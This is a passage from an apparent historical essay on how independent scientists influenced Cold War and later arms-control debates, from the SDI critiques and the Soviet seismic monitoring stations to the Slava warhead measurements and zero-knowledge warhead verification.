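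The panel's second, larger error was its estimate that a weapon firing a beam of fast hydrogen atoms would weigh 40,000 tons. Jastrow put the correct figure at 25 tons. The panel accepted that it had been wrong, but said that Jastrow's figure covered only the accelerator and left out much heavier magnets. Garwin corrected the record before a Senate committee five weeks after the report came out. At the same hearing, Donald Kerr, the director of Los Alamos, described both errors and said that UCS had done the country a service by raising the issues.

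The panel argued that the errors had little bearing on its conclusion, and it was probably right. Carter needed only 160 satellites in his own calculation, yet he still told Congress that the chance of protecting the American population was too remote to guide national policy. The panel also showed how quickly a small number could grow. It took a Livermore estimate that 120 lasers could stop 1,400 missiles launched from one area, given 150 seconds. It then supposed that the Soviet Union would add 3,000 missiles, again close together, with engines so fast that the lasers had only 40 seconds:

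120 × (3,000 ÷ 1,400) × (150 ÷ 40) ≈ 964

At Jastrow's own price of $1 billion a satellite, the United States would have to spend nearly $1 trillion to counter missiles that the panel priced at $50 billion.

Jastrow disputed all the panel's assumptions about the Soviet Union. He used the price of the MX, America's new ten-warhead missile, to argue that the extra missiles would cost between $400 billion and $1 trillion. He thought Soviet planners would never put them all in one area, and doubted that Soviet engineers could build such fast engines before the next century. On his assumptions, about 100 satellites costing $100 billion would be enough. The panel had found a cost ratio of 20 to 1 against the defence, while Jastrow found a ratio of between 4 and 10 to 1 in its favour. They agreed on the price of a satellite but disagreed about what the Soviet Union would build, where and at what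 cost, which physicists could not settle from first principles.

Jastrow suggested, without accusing the panel of lying, that a theorist who gets the answer he expects will check it a little less carefully, and that all of the panel's errors had made SDI look worse. The first claim is hard to dismiss, but the second is doubtful, because at least one estimate was later revised against SDI. In March the panel estimated that the power stations for ground-based lasers would cost $40 billion, and by October Bethe and colleagues put the cost at more than $100 billion. If the two figures describe similar systems, the first report had understated the cost.

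Supporters of SDI also claimed that the critics had already lost the argument in classified meetings. Lowell Wood of Livermore wrote that they had failed to contest his technical points there and then repeated their objections in public. Readers of *Commentary* could not check his account, but they could check the UCS figures, as Jastrow had, because the panel had published them.

The errors stayed in circulation long after they were corrected. Months after the Senate hearing, Jastrow found a popular science magazine still citing 2,400 satellites. Reason's *A Down-to-Earth Guide to Star Wars* admitted that journalists, including its own writer, could not follow the equations and relied on the summaries, some of which said 2,400 and some 90. According to Phyllis Schlafly's *The Politics of Some Scientists*, a chart on a Pentagon wall tracked UCS's falling estimates. More than thirty years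 later, Capital Research Center's *Hair-Trigger Alerts*, a hostile profile of UCS, repeated them. Kendall had good reason to think that a critic's opponents would never stop bringing up a mistake.

### The physicists' own study

The American Physical Society (APS), the main professional body for American physicists, commissioned a separate study because its members disagreed so widely about SDI. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Labs led the group, which also had a member from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory. Its 424-page report, published in April 1987, covered only directed-energy weapons, meaning lasers and particle beams. According to The Scientist's *APS*, the main finding was that the technology would have to improve by factors of between 100 and a million or more. The group thought that even an informed decision about such weapons would require at least another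 decade of intensive research.

This conclusion was more cautious than UCS's. "We did not say whether it will work because we don't know," Patel told reporters, according to Physics Today (1987). Some reporters missed the distinction. A newspaper cutting in the Reagan Library (2025) states that the physicists found space-based lasers would not be feasible.

Wood and Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, attacked the study within weeks. *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* (Holmes 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, sets out their objections. They said that the APS group had made errors of up to a factor of 100, always to SDI's disadvantage. For example, the group thought chemical lasers were at least 100 times too weak. Wood and Canavan thought they were only about 10 times too weak, though even by that estimate the lasers of 1987 were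 far from ready. The study's chairmen answered Canavan on ten technical points (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel 1987).

The society's governing council did the study more harm than Canavan's criticism of its calculations. When the report came out, the council issued a statement against deploying defences soon. The administration's plans for early deployment relied on small homing interceptors, which the group had not studied. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the society, called the council's action political. Members of the study group also objected that the council had combined its own opinions with a selection of their findings. Their open letter was published in Physics Today as *The APS Council and the DEW study* (1987). Canavan kept his criticism separate from the political dispute, telling Physics Today (1987), "The fault is not in the panel's politics but in its math."

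It is hard to establish how much any of these critics changed American policy. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Kurt Gottfried, 1929-2022* credits Gottfried and his colleagues with demonstrating the futility of SDI, and Kendall believed that UCS had led the debate. The cutting in the Reagan Library describes Congress as sceptical of the programme and quotes John Pike of FAS, so reporters were consulting the critics. By then the administration planned to start with 7,000 to 10,000 orbiting interceptors and add lasers later, but it had reason to choose that order regardless of the critics, because interceptors were closer to being ready. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 then removed most of the case for a shield against a massive Soviet attack.

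The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) was still making this argument after the programme ended, telling Congress that space-based missile defence was neither technically nor economically feasible.

### The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership

A 2006 dispute over reactor fuel is a narrower test of influence, because the critics wanted Congress to cut a specific sum. Early that year, President George W. Bush's administration announced the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership (GNEP), a plan to reprocess spent fuel from nuclear power stations, which means dissolving it and separating the plutonium and other heavy elements from the rest of the waste.

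There was a serious case for the plan. American power stations were accumulating spent fuel that would stay dangerous for many thousands of years, and the country had no working site to bury it in. GNEP's designers wanted to burn the separated elements in a new type of reactor, which would leave less long-lived waste. A few countries would supply fuel to the others, giving them less reason to build enrichment or reprocessing plants, which can also make material for bombs. American restraint had not stopped France and Russia from reprocessing.

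SGS had opposed plutonium fuel from the start, and its main objection was still that reprocessing makes plutonium easier to steal. A large power reactor discharges about 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Roughly 1 percent of that, or 200 kilograms, is plutonium, enough for about 25 bombs at 8 kilograms each. While the plutonium remains in the fuel, it is very hard to steal because the surrounding waste is radioactive enough to kill anyone who handles it without shielding. Reprocessing removes that protection. GNEP's designers proposed to leave the plutonium mixed with other heavy elements, but that mixture gives off far less radiation than spent fuel. Opponents of reprocessing also worried that other governments would cite the American example to justify their own plants.

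They also objected to the cost. Fuel made from recycled plutonium is more expensive than fresh uranium fuel, and the new reactors would probably cost more than ordinary ones. Power companies can keep spent fuel in steel and concrete casks for decades at modest cost, so the critics argued that the government could wait for better technology or a burial site. But casks are not a permanent solution, and a country that keeps waiting may never find one.

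The fullest account of what the critics achieved is a 2007 review, published by the MacArthur Foundation, of its programme to create posts for scientists. SGS developed a technical critique of GNEP with MacArthur-funded experts at the Council on Foreign Relations and George Mason University. SGS's own MacArthur grants predated the plan but were broad enough to cover the work. The experts joined a coalition of campaigners that included FAS and UCS, both also MacArthur grantees. Congress then gave GNEP about a third less than the administration had requested for fiscal 2007. The reviewers called this a success story and reported that congressional staff and advocates agreed it would have been impossible without the scientists.

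That claim is much too strong for the evidence. MacArthur commissioned the review, and it also funded the scientists and at least two of the campaigning groups. The advocates the reviewers cite had an obvious interest in the campaign's success. Congressional staff are more reliable sources, though people who have just worked with an expert tend to be generous about how much the expert helped. To the reviewers' credit, they also found that MacArthur's grantees had played only a limited role in the debate over the misuse of biotechnology.

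The cut also had other causes. The reviewers write that moderate Republicans as well as Democrats thought the administration had conceived GNEP in haste, so the scientists were supplying arguments to people who already had doubts. Congress also never passed an ordinary energy spending bill for that year. After the Democrats won both houses in November 2006, it funded most civilian agencies through a stopgap law that kept many programmes near their previous budgets. A new programme seeking a large increase was badly placed under such a law, regardless of physicists' views. The reduction of a third was also measured against the requested budget, not existing spending.

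The scientists probably made the cut easier to defend, and perhaps larger. Showing more than that would require knowing what the appropriators would have done without them, or at least finding the scientists' critique in the appropriators' own papers. In another case mentioned in the same review, a House appropriations subcommittee did cite a scientific panel's work on a proposed new warhead.

### The charge of partisanship

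Opponents have accused these groups of presenting political opinions as science since at least the 1980s. The bluntest version is the Capital Research Center's profile of UCS, written under a pseudonym by a defence consultant and lobbyist. He argues that UCS has opposed missile defence since its founding, treats any imperfect system as worthless, and took positions that matched President Obama's almost exactly. He adds that anyone can join for $35, and that one man enrolled his dog. He also blames UCS for helping to obstruct American missile defences over several decades, though a group's opponents, like a funder's reviewers, have reasons to exaggerate its influence.

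The charge is partly true, since the MIT statement from which UCS grew opposed missile defence in December 1968, before the group had published any report on it. When Jastrow accused the 1984 panel of ideological preconceptions, its members called their views "the unhappy conclusions to which our analysis has inexorably led". That account fits Bethe and Garwin fairly well, since they had published a technical case against missile defence nine months before the MIT statement, but it is less convincing for UCS as an organisation.

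Kendall replied less defensively, telling the American Institute of Physics that no scientific calculation could produce a single right policy on nuclear arms, and that scientists were as entitled to political opinions as anyone else. UCS did not claim to speak for American science, and he said only 15 to 20 percent of its members were scientists. It owed the public technical work that would hold up when opponents checked it. The 1984 study met that standard reasonably well. It contained two bad mistakes, but UCS corrected them within weeks, and the study's main conclusion did not depend on them. The objections to GNEP also appealed to members of both parties.

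UCS's advertising is harder to defend. Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* reports that UCS spent $90,000 on a campaign against SDI in 1985. The television commercial showed a small boy with a teddy bear looking at the stars until an explosion lit up the screen. A full-page newspaper advertisement called SDI "morally repugnant" and said there was "not a shred of scientific evidence that it will work". The panel had been more careful the year before, when it supported research within the limits of the ABM Treaty and declined to rule out eventual success with lasers.

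About 1,000 scientists, including 54 Nobel laureates, signed the Union of Concerned Scientists' statement against the Strategic Defense Initiative. Arno Penzias of Bell Labs, who had shared a Nobel Prize with one of the signatories, refused. He thought the statement "more polemic than science", and said it would be dishonest to lend his scientific credentials to a position on research he had not studied.

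## Verification experiments run by scientists outside government

Critics of missile defence could work from published physics, but claims about verification were harder for outsiders to test. American officials' claim that the Soviet Union could cheat on a treaty unnoticed depended on Soviet rock, ships and attitudes to inspectors, and outsiders had no access to these. Between 1986 and 1989, a small group of American scientists gained that access, took privately funded instruments to the Soviet Union and tried out verification methods that the two governments had not yet agreed to use.

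Scientists outside government began their verification experiments with nuclear tests. Every American president from Eisenhower to Carter had sought a complete ban on testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in 1963, but left out underground tests because the Soviet Union would not accept as many inspections as the United States wanted. In July 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration called the offer propaganda and said nobody could verify a halt to testing.

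### Contacts between American and Soviet scientists

The American and Soviet scientists had first come together over missile defence. After Reagan's speech of March 1983, Soviet academicians formed the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. The committee wrote to Western scientists to ask whether they still thought such defences were futile. FAS replied that it did. Jeremy Stone, its president, had been boycotting the Soviet Union over the exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov, but he then arranged a visit.

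Frank von Hippel, then FAS's chairman, went with him. In Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, he recalls that Evgeny Velikhov, the committee's chairman, met them at the Moscow airport wearing a Princeton tie. Velikhov and his deputy, Roald Sagdeev, both worked on nuclear fusion, and von Hippel doubts this was a coincidence. Nobody expected fusion to make money soon, so the two countries had let their fusion scientists cooperate. Both men spoke good English and had travelled widely.

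The two groups talked for about a year and a half before Gorbachev came to power. Velikhov then became one of his advisers, which made the contact much more useful. At a conference in Copenhagen in autumn 1985, Velikhov proposed that scientists monitor the Soviet test moratorium without waiting for governments. Von Hippel was jet-lagged and missed the point, so Velikhov repeated it on the bus back to the hotel.

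Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group best known for suing the government, had a similar idea for a different reason. He wanted to expose secret American tests, and he thought seismometers outside the Nevada Test Site would detect them. He explains in Columbia University's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026) that he realised funders would reject a project that monitored only the American side, and that a colleague suggested putting stations in both countries.

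Von Hippel and Velikhov organised a workshop in Moscow in May 1986 for groups that might do the monitoring. An association of parliamentarians would take part only if the United States stopped testing too. A seismologist at the US Geological Survey was keen, but von Hippel thought the administration would never have let him go. NRDC had brought its board chairman, Adrian DeWind, who could commit the organisation on the spot. On 28 May DeWind and Velikhov signed an agreement to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country.

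### The stations near Semipalatinsk

Velikhov wanted the Americans back within a month, but NRDC had no seismologists and had not yet raised any money. Cochran told Columbia University that he and DeWind walked into a meeting of funders in New York and left with half a million dollars from each of three foundations. But his earlier account, in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987), gives a total of about $1 million raised in three weeks. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) puts the cost of the first year at $2.4 million, about two-thirds of UCS's budget at the time.

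Charles Archambeau, a geophysicist at the University of Colorado, recruited the team, mostly from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego and the University of Nevada. Scripps lent most of the first instruments. Before the workshop, DeWind had also briefed the deputy secretary of state, who wrote back asking him to keep American policy in mind but neither endorsed nor opposed the project. NRDC took the letter as permission. The government then granted an export licence in little more than a week.

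When the team reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment, Velikhov was in hospital and officials told them they could not go to the test site. Cochran got round the refusal by signing a memorandum in which he conceded that the project did not need to record nuclear weapons tests. On 9 July the team set up its first station at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan.

Von Hippel says that hardliners in the Politburo then objected, Gorbachev told Velikhov that they might have to give up the idea, and Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The documents suggest that the project was less of a surprise to the leadership than this story implies. *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), in which the Central Committee approved the stations, has the same date as the first installation. It accepted the recommendations of a memo that the foreign minister, the defence minister and other officials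 had written on 25 June, before the Americans arrived. The hardliners may still have complained, but senior officials had been preparing the decision for at least two weeks. The Central Committee also ordered an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations. The Reagan administration was therefore right that Moscow wanted publicity, though this did not affect whether the seismometers worked.

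By the end of August the team had three stations about 200 kilometres from the test site. Scripps then ordered more than $600,000 worth of better equipment, including seismometers for boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep in granite, where there is less noise than at the surface. According to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, the scientists designed the stations to the standard of a planned global research network so the data would be useful to seismologists whatever happened to the test ban.

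The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and insisted on switching the stations off for each explosion. A military official flew in a few days before each test to seal the instruments, and another came the day after to let the scientists restart them. Because of delays, the stations were at first down about half the time. Such an arrangement would make no sense in a real treaty, but Cochran answered that a treaty network would be looking for secret tests, and that NRDC was now getting advance notice of explosions that Moscow had never announced before. The Americans still could not show that their stations would detect a Soviet nuclear test, because they were never allowed to record one.

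### What the seismologists learned

They could measure the background noise, which limits how small an explosion a station can detect, and how well seismic waves travelled through the region. Both mattered because a country might try to hide a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the signal. Archambeau and two colleagues had calculated in 1986 that 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could enforce a one-kiloton limit even if the Soviet Union tried to hide tests this way. They assumed that the Soviet Union had quiet enough sites and that high-frequency waves would travel far through its old, stable rock. Cochran reported in April 1987 that the first data from Kazakhstan were consistent with both assumptions.

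That September, the team set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons (0.01 and 0.02 kilotons) near the test site while three American congressmen and a group of reporters watched. The explosions were a good test of the instruments' sensitivity, although the team had not tried to muffle the blasts.

The stations also helped with a dispute about Soviet compliance with the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which barred both countries from testing weapons of more than 150 kilotons. The United States had not ratified the treaty, and the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union was breaking it. Officials estimated the size of Soviet tests from pressure waves that had traveled through the Earth to distant seismometers. The rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of these waves than the rock beneath Kazakhstan, so a Soviet bomb produces a stronger signal than an American one of the same size.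 Applying the Nevada scale to Soviet tests would therefore overestimate their size.

Scientists could use the Kazakh stations to measure the difference. A seismic wave loses as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it does going the other way. The United States knew the size of its own tests, so a recording of one in Kazakhstan would show how much the signal weakened along the way, and analysts could use the result to correct their estimates of Soviet tests. The preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance. But only the government had the exact yields of the American tests, so only it could make full use of NRDC's recordings.

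### Obstacles in Washington

NRDC had more trouble with the American half of the project. The administration refused to let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites around Nevada unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred method for measuring large tests. CORRTEX measures the size of an explosion by how fast the shock wave destroys an electrical cable in a hole close to the bomb. The administration wanted Moscow to accept this method before the Senate voted on the 1974 treaty, and control over the visas gave it some leverage.

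The Soviet government would not let its seismologists go to the demonstration. They received seven-day visas and, working in California, chose the Nevada sites using slides, rock samples and geological maps. Cochran complained that American scientists had more freedom to do research in the Soviet Union than Soviet scientists had in the United States. The dispute eventually eased, and in April 1988 a separate demonstration at the Nevada stations used three ten-ton explosions.

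The project's clearest political effect came on 8 August 1986, when the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, the first time it had adopted a binding moratorium. NRDC credited the project with winning over moderates such as Les Aspin, who saw it as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. The team had installed its first seismometers only a month before the vote and had hardly any data, so Soviet permission for the stations was apparently enough to persuade them. Negotiators from the House and Senate dropped the measure just before the Reykjavik summit that October, and Reagan never accepted a complete ban.

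In *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko argue that the project got deadlocked negotiations moving, partly by showing that the accusations of Soviet cheating were wrong. It probably helped, but relations between the two governments were improving for many other reasons, and the negotiators eventually adopted the method the administration had wanted all along.

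### Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment

NRDC's seismologists built on decades of government research. In 1959 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency began Project Vela, a programme to detect nuclear explosions underground, in the atmosphere and in space. It paid for satellites, large groups of linked seismometers, university research, and a worldwide network of more than 100 standard seismic stations. Before Vela, seismology was a small and rather poorly funded science. No foundation could have financed a programme of that size for so long.

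The American and Soviet governments also ran the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988, which no private group could have arranged. American weapons scientists used CORRTEX to measure a nuclear explosion at Semipalatinsk, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. Both teams placed instruments in a borehole within tens of metres of the one that held the warhead. The US Senate approved the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty two years later.

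Von Hippel told Columbia University that the experiment solved "an artificial problem", because seismologists could already explain why Soviet tests looked too large. Cochran recalled seismologists telling him that their own method had proved more accurate than CORRTEX, but said he did not know whether this was true. The seismologists may well have been right about the science. But the administration and the Senate also needed to be persuaded, and they trusted measurements that American weapons laboratories had made at the test site.

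Some evidence suggests that the private project helped lead to the official Joint Verification Experiment. Viktor Mikhailov, who ran the Soviet laboratory responsible for nuclear testing, sat quietly through the May 1986 workshop and later led the Soviet side of the experiment. Von Hippel thinks the workshop may have shown Mikhailov that cooperation with Americans was possible. He does not know whether Velikhov had any part in arranging the experiment.

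Private money was most useful at the start, when the US government opposed a test ban and had no wish to show that one was feasible. NRDC had a station running in Kazakhstan six weeks after signing the agreement. Christopher Paine, an aide to Senator Edward Kennedy, drafted legislation that moved the stations to the Air Force's budget after a few years, and the Scripps team carried on with federal money.

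### The Black Sea experiment

On the flight back from the Nevada demonstration, Cochran and Velikhov decided to work next on nuclear weapons at sea. Long-range cruise missiles on ships had become a serious obstacle in the talks on strategic weapons. The missiles are small, and the nuclear and conventional versions often look identical. At their summit in December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed to experiment with ways of telling them apart, but no experiments had followed. The US Navy opposed limits on the missiles and did not want Soviet inspectors on its ships.

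FAS and the Committee of Soviet Scientists had been working on detecting warheads since 1987, with von Hippel leading the American side and Sagdeev the Soviet side. According to Cochran's *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011), von Hippel wanted to disprove the American government's position that nobody could verify the dismantling of warheads, and Sagdeev wanted to disprove a claim by a fellow academician, Valeri Barsukov, that radiation detectors could find warheads from kilometres away. The joint study, *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990), found that detectors could pick up an ordinary unshielded warhead at tens of metres.

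To test this on a real weapon, Cochran bought $70,000 worth of germanium detectors, which measure the energy of gamma rays precisely enough to identify the material that emitted them. He first asked Velikhov to promise him a warhead. Yuli Khariton, who directed one of the Soviet weapons laboratories, later told von Hippel that he had strongly objected and that Gorbachev had overruled him.

On 5 July 1989 the Soviet Navy anchored the cruiser *Slava* off Yalta with one nuclear-armed cruise missile aboard. One of the two American detectors had broken on the journey. Cochran learned the night before that he would have ten minutes to take measurements, and a KGB officer stood over the team to enforce the limit. He and Steve Fetter, a physicist at the University of Maryland, stretched the time to 24 minutes by calling some of the readings "setup" and "calibration".

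Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) reported in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* that the warhead's gamma rays clearly showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The gamma rays also revealed traces of uranium-232, which forms in reactors, so the Soviet Union must have made the warhead's uranium from reprocessed reactor fuel.

The detector had to be very close to the missile. At 73 centimetres from the warhead it registered 393 counts a second, of which the team attributed about 22 to natural background radiation. The other 371 came from the warhead. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so at 3 metres the warhead would have added only as much as the background:

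371 × (0.73 ÷ 3)² ≈ 22

The gamma-ray background above the ship varied by about a factor of two, so an inspector much farther away could not have told the warhead from the ship by counting gamma rays. Fetter and colleagues estimated that, from about 4 metres away, the detector could have identified the uranium and plutonium by the energies of their gamma rays.

Soviet helicopters carrying large neutron detectors got the best results, finding the warhead from about 70 metres. Soviet scientists later told Cochran that they had used the same equipment to spy on American ships. Two other Soviet instruments failed to find the warhead. One of them, a gamma-ray telescope from Barsukov's own institute, stayed on shore.

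Nobody on the American team thought such detectors could enforce a ban against a determined cheat. A crew could hide a warhead behind shielding or near a ship's reactor, though inspectors might notice the shielding. The experiment did not persuade the Pentagon either. Cochran suggested to General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that both countries move the short-range nuclear weapons on their surface ships ashore. Powell replied in December 1989 that, among other problems, nobody had found an effective way to verify this. In autumn 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each promised to remove the weapons without verification.

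The *Slava* experiment produced the only unclassified gamma-ray record of a nuclear warhead. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) mentions it in discussing how anyone could prove that a satellite carries a warhead. Cochran thought the politics of the experiment had mattered more than the physics. He wrote that officials ignored scholarly papers but found it hard to ignore a demonstration attended by reporters and congressmen.

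Fetter and colleagues concluded that a short measurement would not reveal the design of the warhead, but Russian weapons laboratories disagreed. Scientists at Livermore then compared the data with their library of American designs and, as Cochran heard it, worked out that the warhead was a two-stage weapon fuelled with highly enriched uranium. Cochran thought this did not harm Soviet security. But the outside scientists had misjudged what the data could reveal because they had no secret designs to compare them with. A government deciding whether to admit inspectors would have to assume that the inspectors had such designs.

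### Checking a warhead without learning its design

To count nuclear warheads, inspectors would need to confirm that an object in a sealed container was a real warhead, but its owner would not let them learn how it worked. Treaties between Washington and Moscow have mostly avoided this problem by counting missiles, bombers and submarines instead. That leaves out warheads in storage and short-range weapons, and in 2014 each country had more than 4,000 of these.

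The usual solution is an information barrier, a computer that measures the object and displays only "yes" or "no". But the owner might rig the computer to approve a fake, or the inspector might rig it to record secrets. Alexander Glaser of SGS mentioned the problem over lunch to David Dobkin, a computer scientist and dean at Princeton, who told him that computer scientists called what he wanted a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Glaser recruited Boaz Barak, a cryptographer at Microsoft, and Robert Goldston, a fusion physicist who had run the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and had a supply of neutrons. The three published their method in 2014 in *A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification*. Some researchers now hope to use zero-knowledge methods to check claims about AI computing.

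Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the principle with a game. Alice has two cups of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number without revealing it. She secretly prepares two buckets, each with enough marbles to bring the total to 100 once she adds a cup. Bob decides which cup goes into which bucket and then counts. If both buckets contain 100, the cups probably matched, and Bob still doesn't know how many marbles they held.

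In a warhead inspection, neutrons replace the marbles:

1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead that the inspector accepts as real, and on the total that every detector should show at the end.
2. The owner privately fires neutrons through a warhead of the same type and records how many reach each detector behind it. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the pattern is a kind of X-ray picture and is highly secret.
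3. Still in private, the owner exposes fresh detectors to enough neutrons to fill in the difference between this pattern and the agreed total. This is the preload.
4. The inspector chooses the angle of the measurement. The owner brings out the preloaded sets for that angle, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the item under inspection.
5. They fire neutrons through both objects and count the result. If the objects match and the owner has been honest, every detector shows the agreed total, apart from random variation.

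Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 counts, the figure used in simulations that Glaser (2015) presented at Los Alamos. A detector at one point behind a true warhead gains 3,200 counts, so the owner preloads it with 1,800. A hoax that lets more neutrons through adds 3,500, and the detector reads 5,300. The standard deviation of these random counts is the square root of the expected total, or about 71, so the reading is about four standard deviations too high (300 ÷ 71). A true warhead would produce a reading this high by chance less than once in 10,000 measurements, and a real inspection would use many detectors.

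The random variation in the counts must not reveal the secret number either. If the owner could preload exactly 1,800 counts every time, only the other 3,200 would vary, and an inspector who saw enough results could calculate the secret number from their spread. But the owner also uses neutrons for the preload, so it varies randomly as well. The variances of 1,800 and 3,200 add up to 5,000, as they would for any other split, and the inspector sees the same spread as if there had been no warhead in the way.

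### Why the inspector chooses at random

A dishonest owner could prepare a special detector for the hoax, with a preload of 1,500 to go with the hoax's 3,500. The total would be a perfect 5,000. The trick works only if the inspector puts that detector behind the hoax:

| | Honest preload (1,800) | False preload (1,500) |
|---|---|---|
| True warhead (adds 3,200) | 5,000 | 4,700 |
| Hoax (adds 3,500) | 5,300 | 5,000 |

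With one reference warhead and one hoax, the inspector has a one in two chance of choosing the pairing that exposes the fraud, in which both readings are wrong. The owner cannot avoid detection by giving both detectors the false preload, because the true warhead would then produce a reading of 4,700 every time. If the inspector runs the test five times, with new detectors each time, the owner's chance of going undetected falls to one in 32.

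The owner might instead preload every detector with 1,650, halfway between the two values. The hoax would then read 5,150 and the true warhead 4,850, each only about two standard deviations from the target. One such result might be chance, but over four measurements the error would add up to 600 in an expected total of 20,000, again more than four standard deviations.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a larger inspection in which the owner presents nine hoaxes along with one reference warhead. The fraud succeeds completely if the inspector happens to match the only honest preload with the reference, a one-in-ten chance. If a wrong pairing also has a 10 percent chance of passing, the owner escapes detection 19 percent of the time. A government might not attempt fraud at those odds, and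 the inspector could lower them by testing again.

### The trial and who paid for it

Private money again paid for part of the early work. The Simons Foundation of Vancouver gave a seed grant through the disarmament group Global Zero, according to *Physicists developing novel technique that could facilitate nuclear disarmament* (2014). Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) lists $162,500 from Global Zero, presumably the Simons grant, and $100,000 from the State Department. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which makes American warheads, then committed $3.5 million over five years. MacArthur and Carnegie also supported the physical trial.

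NRDC ran its experiment in the 1980s against the US government's wishes, but Glaser and Goldston had federal support almost from the beginning and ran theirs at a federal laboratory. The foundations contributed much less than the government did, although they had been funding SGS, where Glaser worked, for years.

The trial's detectors had no electronics that either side could tamper with. Each was a glass tube of gel containing tiny droplets, and a fast neutron could turn a droplet into a visible bubble. The team had planned to use a steel-encased test object, but the published trial used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a cover. Philippe and colleagues preloaded seven detectors and compared five arrangements of cubes, with an expected total of about 1,200 bubbles in each detector.

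The arrangement that matched the reference passed, and its results looked like random noise. Three false arrangements failed by a wide margin: a mirror image, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. In a fourth, the team replaced one steel cube with aluminium. A matching object would produce a result that far off about once in 77 tries, and the team recommended a stricter test or more repetition for such small changes. The team used only one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. The trial showed that the preload works in practice, but not how well the method would distinguish a real warhead from a good fake.

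*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) proposes a version that uses slower neutrons to target a weapon's fissile material, and presents computer simulations testing it. Fetter, who had measured the *Slava*'s warhead 25 years earlier, called the Princeton idea elegant and said the main question was whether anyone could put it into practice.

In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, one of the American weapons laboratories, raised doubts about the method. They admired the inspector's last-minute choice and thought other inspection methods could use it, but pointed out that the method protects secrets only when the test succeeds. If the neutron source stops too early or the warhead is slightly out of line, part of the preload shows through and the inspector learns something about the design. An honest owner could therefore lose secrets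 through a technical fault, and even tiny errors could add up over many inspections. The Sandia scientists suggested mixing the detectors together before counting them, so that the inspector could not tell which part of the picture was wrong, but were not sure this would hide everything.

A more basic limitation is that the test compares objects but cannot identify them. If every container is empty, they will all match. The inspector needs another reason to believe the reference warhead is real, and the test cannot detect warheads the owner has hidden elsewhere. Glaser and his colleagues suggested that inspectors choose a reference from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to put fakes on the weapons it relies on. The two governments would then have to jointly guard that warhead and bring it to every inspection.

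## Independent public estimates of arsenals, fissile material and AI computing

An inspector who suspects a country of hiding warheads needs an estimate of how many it has built and how much plutonium or highly enriched uranium it had available. Governments mostly keep these numbers secret, and the public figures come largely from two small groups. The Nuclear Information Project at FAS counts warheads, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), which SGS runs, estimates stocks of both materials. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, now makes similar estimates of the computing capacity of AI data centres.

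### The published totals

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated count, estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026. Armed forces had 9,745 of these available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Carnegie, Ploughshares, two smaller foundations and individual donors pay for the work.

MacArthur gave SGS $2.12 million in 2005 to set up the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM). Campbell's *Woodrow Wilson School awarded $2.2 million* names Frank von Hippel and the Brazilian physicist José Goldemberg as its first chairmen. Its founding members came from 14 countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) gives world stocks of about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of plutonium separated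 from spent fuel. Most of the uranium is in weapons or available for them, while most of the plutonium is civilian or covered by government promises not to use it in weapons.

| Country | Warheads, 2026 | Plutonium in or available for weapons, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 88 tonnes |
| United States | 5,042 | 38.4 tonnes |
| China | 620 | about 3 tonnes |
| France | 370 | about 6 tonnes |
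| United Kingdom | 225 | 3.2 tonnes |
| India | 190 | under 1 tonne |
| Pakistan | 170 | under 1 tonne |
| Israel | 90 | under 1 tonne |
| North Korea | 60 | under 1 tonne |
| World | 12,187 | about 140 tonnes |

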